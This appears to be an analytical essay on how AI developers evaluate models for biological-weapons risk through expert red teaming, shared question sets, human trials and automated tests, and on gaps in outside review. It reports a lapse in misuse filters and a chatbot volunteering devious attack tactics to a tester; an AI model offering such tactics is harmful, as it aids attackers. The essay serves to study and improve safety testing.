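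The main weakness is that Anthropic seldom has to use these rules. Review is required only when a model crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public report also omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. A model could be extremely dangerous in biology without triggering a review. Outside scrutiny of biology does happen, as when MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, but the policy doesn't guarantee it.

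Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand a review. It had not demanded one for the Risk Report Anthropic published in August, and thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it should at least do so next time.

That report contained a good argument for outside scrutiny. Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological misuse had not run for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". The February report had not considered these platforms.

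A reviewer could easily have missed this too. Someone who reads a company's report can test its arguments but will struggle to notice a danger that the company has overlooked. Finding one requires the freedom to look around, or at least to ask awkward questions. Anthropic gave its own model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and asked it to check the August draft for omissions. Anthropic then published the resulting criticisms, including that it could have described a fully redacted incident in more abstract terms. This was unusually open, but Mythos 5 is not an independent reviewer because it is Anthropic's own product.

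### Whether the government could do the reviewing

The cleared biologist in the earlier example would most naturally work for the government, but the US government has moved towards reviewing AI models for a different danger, hacking. In June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order that sets up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Developers can choose to give agencies 30 days to examine a new model before its release, but the review does not cover biology, as mattsbiodefense (2026) pointed out in *Five Things*.

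The White House had also lost much of its biology expertise. As many as 30 people there worked on biological security at the end of the Biden administration, according to former officials quoted in *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, an August 2026 Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The team shrank quickly after Trump returned to office, and at times nobody there worked solely on the subject. Reviewing secret biology results requires both a security clearance and expertise, but those who filled in included a junior fellow without a clearance and two CIA employees with little expertise in the field.

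The former officials spoke anonymously. A White House official replied that the administration's commitment to dealing with these risks was "clear and ongoing" but did not address the questions about staffing. By August there were signs of renewed interest, including a series of briefings on biological risks between OpenAI, the White House and half a dozen agencies. The lost staff had mainly coordinated agencies and advised senior officials, so scientists elsewhere in government may still be able to review a company's tests, but the White House would have fewer of its own people to advise it on whether those reviews were sound.

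## Why expert-led testing became the usual method

OpenAI asked outside experts about biological weapons before Anthropic did. It began recruiting specialists to test GPT-4 in August 2022, six months before Gryphon started working with language model developers, according to the Frontier Model Forum. It recruited 41 researchers and professionals, whose fields included biological risk, chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. They tried early versions of the model and versions with unfinished safeguards. Microsoft, which learned of GPT-4 in October 2022, gave a small group of national security specialists access to the raw model and interviewed them about the dangers.

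OpenAI wanted to know which of many possible risks deserved a closer look. It listed 13 main fields, so an even split would have put about three people on each. OpenAI found the exercise very useful but said it was not a comprehensive evaluation of possible risks.

Anthropic examined a single field in much more depth than OpenAI had, and it hired a firm whose business was assessing biological dangers, whereas OpenAI had recruited individuals. Gryphon repeated its questions and compared the model with simulated earlier versions, which made the results closer to measurements than to impressions. Each of these features appears in later tests, though they seldom all appear in the same one.

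### How the findings entered Anthropic's policy

Anthropic (2023) used the red teaming in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the protection levels laboratories use for dangerous organisms. A level 2 model shows early signs of dangerous abilities but does not yet pose a catastrophic risk. Anthropic's example closely matches what the specialists had reported that summer: a system that gives weapons-related information a search engine can't find, but too unreliably to be useful.

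Anthropic put Claude 2 at level 2 and cited the red teaming as one reason. It also wrote that it had run its biology tests on "a model similar to Claude 2", which is a better clue to which version was tested than Senator Blumenthal's remark at the hearing.

A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic had not yet made this comparison, although its most important threshold depended on it.

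Anthropic promised not to release a level 3 model until world-class experts, working with people skilled at prompting, had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it. It expected this to take at least "many dozens of hours" for each subject, and ruled out using students or people with only general expertise. The experts would judge the answers by their sophistication, accuracy, usefulness, detail and frequency, nearly the same qualities Anthropic had listed in July. But they would test the product with its safeguards on, whereas the 2023 specialists had worked without the monitoring tools.

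Anthropic also promised to test for level 3 abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power it would take to train the model using unimproved methods. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still six times short of the dangerous level in effective compute. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be below that level.

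Anthropic would also test every three months, to catch improvements from further training or new tools. At the growth rates Amodei had given senators, a fourfold increase would take about six to ten months, so the three-month deadline would usually come first. Repeating the 2023 exercise that often would take 600 hours a year for biology alone. Anthropic said it was instead working with outside experts on "a more systematized version" of the red teaming. It suggested starting with a simple multiple-choice test and using slower methods only if the model did well.

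### Gryphon's questions at OpenAI

Casagrande told Schumer's forum in December 2023 that Gryphon was helping several developers build tests they could use continually. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes questions and marking rules that OpenAI designed with Gryphon. OpenAI chose the firm for its experience with dangerous biological agents "in a national security setting". Experts and novices answered the questions using the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o that did not refuse.

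OpenAI also ran an automated test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, on which GPT-4o scored 69 per cent by a measure called "consensus@10". The model answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts. Gryphon used a different standard, "accurately at least sometimes". Suppose a model picks the right option 30 per cent of the time and the same wrong option otherwise. In ten tries, it will be right at least once 97 per cent of the time, but the right option will be its most common answer only about 5 per cent of the time. Consensus scores are therefore a better guide to what a user who can't recognise the right answer would get.

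In December, OpenAI (2024) published the system card for o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. For one of the tests it described, Gryphon found virologists and molecular biologists who described problems they had solved in the laboratory. OpenAI turned their accounts into 50 open-ended questions about troubleshooting that is not widely known. In a separate exercise called "expert probing", six biologists answered long questions about biological risk.

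OpenAI reused experts' answers as well as the questions. It compared o1's answers with ones that experts had written for the GPT-4o study using the internet, choosing at random from the three that had scored highest. OpenAI reported that the version of o1 without safeguards was judged more accurate 75 per cent of the time. Experts had to write their answers only once, so comparing a new model with them required only marking.

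By August 2025, software was also grading answers. OpenAI used an older model to grade its gpt-oss models' long answers, after checking the older model's grades against those of a trusted biosecurity expert and revising the grading rules. OpenAI gave the same questions to Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek models, which come from Chinese developers. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which also describes tests of OpenAI's models, lists two question sets built with Gryphon.

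Using the same questions for years makes models easier to compare, but it also preserves any mistakes in the questions or their marking rules. If the rules accept a wrong answer, every new model that gives that answer will get credit for it. Outsiders can't check for such mistakes. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique of the o1-preview tests, says that OpenAI and Gryphon shared no example questions, so readers can't tell exactly how hard the tacit knowledge test is.

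### Biology tests of Claude from 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 Anthropic began a formal partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote that it shared lessons from its work on other kinds of weapon, and that the agency adapted them for nuclear and radiological risks. Government specialists question Claude in a classified setting and share only high-level results with the company. This is the clearest documented case of another organisation building on Anthropic's earlier work.

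In the summer of 2024, three groups of people answered questions from biosecurity staff at Deloitte, which had by then taken over Gryphon's team. The groups were novices with a science degree, people with a degree in a relevant field, and experts with a relevant doctorate. Their scores became the human baseline for later models.

The system cards for three later models name most of the outside organisations and their tasks.

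| Model | Outside organisation | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Deloitte | Questioned the model for three days, wrote 33 knowledge questions and graded the plans in the planning trial |
| | SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science | Helped develop long virology tasks for the model to do itself |
| | SecureBio | Supplied a virology test that includes images |
| | SepalAI and Mercor | Supplied participants for the planning trial |
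| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Dyno Therapeutics | Set and graded a task in designing RNA sequences |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Frontier Design Group | Ran an exercise on protecting a crop from an engineered disease |
| | Dyno Therapeutics | Partnered on two tests of predicting and designing biological sequences |

Anthropic also kept using SecureBio's virology test and the long virology tasks for the two 2026 models. More than a dozen experts, whom Anthropic did not name, questioned Mythos Preview about biological and chemical weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had run most of its tests of Mythos 5.1 in-house. The outside organisations mainly write tests, grade answers or provide people.

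Companies across the industry now use some of the same tests. The large developers share SecureBio's 322-question virology test through the Frontier Model Forum. SecureBio also used it on an unreleased model, apparently one of OpenAI's. Anthropic said in October 2023 that it wanted a common standard for comparing different companies' models, and these shared tests partly provide one.

Expensive tests have spread much less, and in 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited only Anthropic with a trial on human participants.

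### What the record says about why it spread

The best-documented explanation is that the companies lacked the expertise. OpenAI said it chose Gryphon for its experience, and Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it would consult outside experts to settle its biological threat models. Anthropic's crowdworker study had already raised doubts about ordinary testers. This explanation applies less as the companies hire their own specialists. By September 2026, Anthropic had both internal and external experts putting questions to its models, and some of its science fellows had taken part for the first time.

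There is also good evidence that developers wanted experts' work in a reusable form. Anthropic and Casagrande both said so in 2023, and OpenAI's system cards show developers reusing such work. None of these documents gives saving expert time as the motive, but a test that experts have to mark by hand shows how much time reuse can save. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, needed 15 experts to rate one model's open-ended answers, with roughly 200 to 400 answers each. At five minutes an answer and 300 answers each, that would take 375 hours, two and a half times the expert hours Anthropic used in 2023, and the experts would have to repeat the work for the next model.

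The same few organisations appear repeatedly in this work. Gryphon worked on RAND's trial and for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Signature Science has worked on tests of both companies' models. Frontier Design Group, which ran Anthropic's crop exercise, also contributed to the study by Ackerman and colleagues. A shortage of qualified firms plausibly made different companies' tests look alike, since each firm would bring similar methods to each client. But it can't explain why the companies wanted the tests, and it probably slowed the tests' spread.

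Another possible reason is that officials already understood biological weapons. Someone who has worked in biodefence knows how to use a contractor's threat assessment but may not know what a score on a language benchmark means. Anthropic's briefings in 2023 and its partnership with the nuclear agency fit this explanation, but they show only that officials were interested. The explanation is mostly inference, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave officials' familiarity with the subject as a reason for its choice of method.

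Public commitments came too late to explain how expert-led testing began. Companies made them to the White House in July 2023, after OpenAI had tested GPT-4 and when Anthropic's exercise was nearly over. The commitments may well have helped keep the practice going, because a company that has publicly agreed to outside testing would find it embarrassing to stop. Ackerman and colleagues also credit the commitments with encouraging developers to build standard sets of questions.

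By 2026, legal duties had also become part of the reason. Anthropic now engages outside evaluators under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which explains how it meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. A company that must document how it assesses severe risks has an additional reason to involve outsiders, though that doesn't mean the law or the code requires a biologist to question a model for three days.

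### Whether other companies followed Anthropic

OpenAI and Microsoft used specialists before Anthropic did, so Anthropic's example can't have caused the general practice. All three companies had models that could discuss dangerous science and too few staff who could judge the answers. OpenAI and Microsoft would probably have kept using outside biologists even if Anthropic had never worked with Gryphon.

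In its policy, Anthropic credited the research group ARC Evals with developing the framework and giving substantial advice, and mentioned policy proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States.

Anthropic probably had more influence on how biology testing was done. Gryphon's staff had spent months learning how to question Claude, and would naturally have used the same skills for their next client. Anthropic also described its method to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. But OpenAI may have hired Gryphon for the same reasons Anthropic did, and it did not mention Gryphon's work on Claude when it explained its choice.

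### When experts disagree

The "world-class experts" who test models don't always agree. In March 2025 Anthropic called the conclusions of its expert red teaming "mixed". Some experts saw improved knowledge, while others saw too many critical failures. Both could have been right, since a model can learn many facts and still make one mistake that ruins the plan. Which matters more depends on whether the user would notice the mistake.

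Two months later, Deloitte's specialists tested Opus 4 with and without its usual safety training. Anthropic asked for a detailed report on whether releasing the model without the stricter ASL-3 protections would meaningfully increase the risk, but did not set a pass mark. Anthropic reported that the specialists found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but that the model still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

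Scores don't remove the problem if people award them. Opus 4 beat the human experts on 17 of Deloitte's 33 questions, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten them on 18. Anthropic considered the test unreliable because people had graded it. Even with perfect grading, the score of a model that wins about half the time would typically vary by nearly three questions out of 33 by chance, so a difference of one doesn't show that either model is better.

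By 2026 Anthropic had a standard scale for experts to rate how much the model adds, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Mythos Preview got a median rating of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Anthropic wrote that two biologists gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4.

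A shared scale makes disagreements easier to see. When three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, two gave it a 3, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the other gave it a 0. With so few raters, the choice between the median (3) and the average (2) changes the result by a full point.

The size of the panel also affects how often it will miss a dangerous model. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it would treat top ratings from at least a third of the experts, and at least three of them, as a meaningful sign that the model could plausibly help develop new weapons. Suppose half of all qualified experts would give some future model the top rating. A randomly chosen panel of twelve would reach the required four top ratings 93 per cent of the time, while a panel of six would reach the required three only 66 per cent of the time.

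MCNAIR thought fewer than ten experts might have tested Mythos 5.1 and urged Anthropic to recruit more. It agreed that the model was probably below the threshold for new weapons, but objected that this judgement depended "inordinately" on a few people's opinions.

### Automated tests take over the routine work

In March 2025 Anthropic said it wanted to test its models more often, with software doing more of the testing, analysis and reporting. It largely did so for small updates. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, which covers an updated version of Opus 4, lists automated biology tests for the ASL-3 level. Anthropic has since said that it may skip slow methods, such as trials with people, when a model is not among its most advanced.

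But Anthropic designed most of these tests to show that a model falls below a danger threshold, so a low score is reassuring, while a high score means only that the model may be dangerous and needs closer study. On SecureBio's virology test, even Sonnet 3.7 had passed the experts' average by the time Anthropic tested Opus 4. On the two long virology tasks, Anthropic considered a score above 0.80 notable. Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72, and Mythos Preview exceeded the threshold on both, with 0.81 and 0.94.

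Once models pass the tests, people have to make the difficult decisions again. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of the company's most objective tests, leaving it with less certain evidence. Anthropic also dropped an automated test of creative biology because expert red teaming had superseded it. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September system card, described Anthropic's assessments for its higher thresholds as having drifted from formal tests to "largely vibe checks".

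That is a fair description of the trend. It is a little harsh, since the experts use a written scale and have to explain what is wrong with a plan. Automated tests now do most of the routine checking for known weapons, but judgements about new ones still depend heavily on people, as all the judgements did in 2023.

MCNAIR calls for developers to build harder automated tests, partly because expert reviews may become too slow as models improve. Developers of such tests must also judge how many resources to give the model. In Dyno's RNA task, people had two to three hours, while the model had a limited allowance of text and computing time. MCNAIR estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the score may understate what the model can do.

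### What experts can still add

An expert may notice a danger that a fixed set of questions might miss, because those questions test only for what their writers anticipated. David Relman, a microbiologist and federal biosecurity adviser, described one such case to The New York Times in 2026. When he tested a chatbot for an unnamed major AI company, it offered tactical ideas for an attack that he had not thought to ask about. He said it showed a "level of deviousness and cunning that I just found chilling", according to Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'* (2026).

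His account is still one person's reaction to one test. It doesn't show whether the plan would have worked, how often the chatbot would produce something similar, or whether an attacker could have come up with the same ideas alone. It would be most useful to a developer as a lead. Other experts could check the ideas, and the developer could add any sound ones to its tests and safeguards.

Experts also catch mistakes that make an answer useless. Those who tested Mythos 5.1 found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that were guesses. The model's answers included assurances that practical obstacles wouldn't matter, but its plans changed readily when someone challenged them. People who knew what to challenge caught more of the errors, while others carried them into their plans. A developer needs both expert and beginner testers to learn what the model can do for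 a skilled user and how much of that a beginner can get from it in ordinary use.

Expertise in one field is not always enough to judge a model's help. Several people who tested Mythos Preview concluded that it helped most with the subjects they knew least about. One of them warned that this might partly be an illusion, since people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field. The same warning applies to Gryphon's 2023 finding that experienced scientists got help mostly with subjects outside their training. A panel can reduce the problem by having a specialist in each subject check the relevant part of a plan, but someone must still judge whether the parts work together.

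In the crop exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams did only slightly better than teams of general microbiologists, and the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart. But the specialists noticed that several disease-resistance genes conflicted, which the model had not mentioned. A small technical point like this can decide whether a plan works but may barely affect an overall score.

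Expert judgement will become less reliable as models overtake the people judging them. Anthropic says that Fable 5 already outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. An expert who is worse than the model at a task may reject a correct answer because it is unfamiliar, or accept a wrong one because it seems sophisticated.

Measurements can sometimes replace expert opinion. Dyno had unpublished experimental results for its RNA task, so its graders could score the model's predictions against them. Nobody can safely test a complete plan to make a biological weapon by experiment. Developers can measure harmless parts of the process, but they still have to ask experts whether the whole plan would work.
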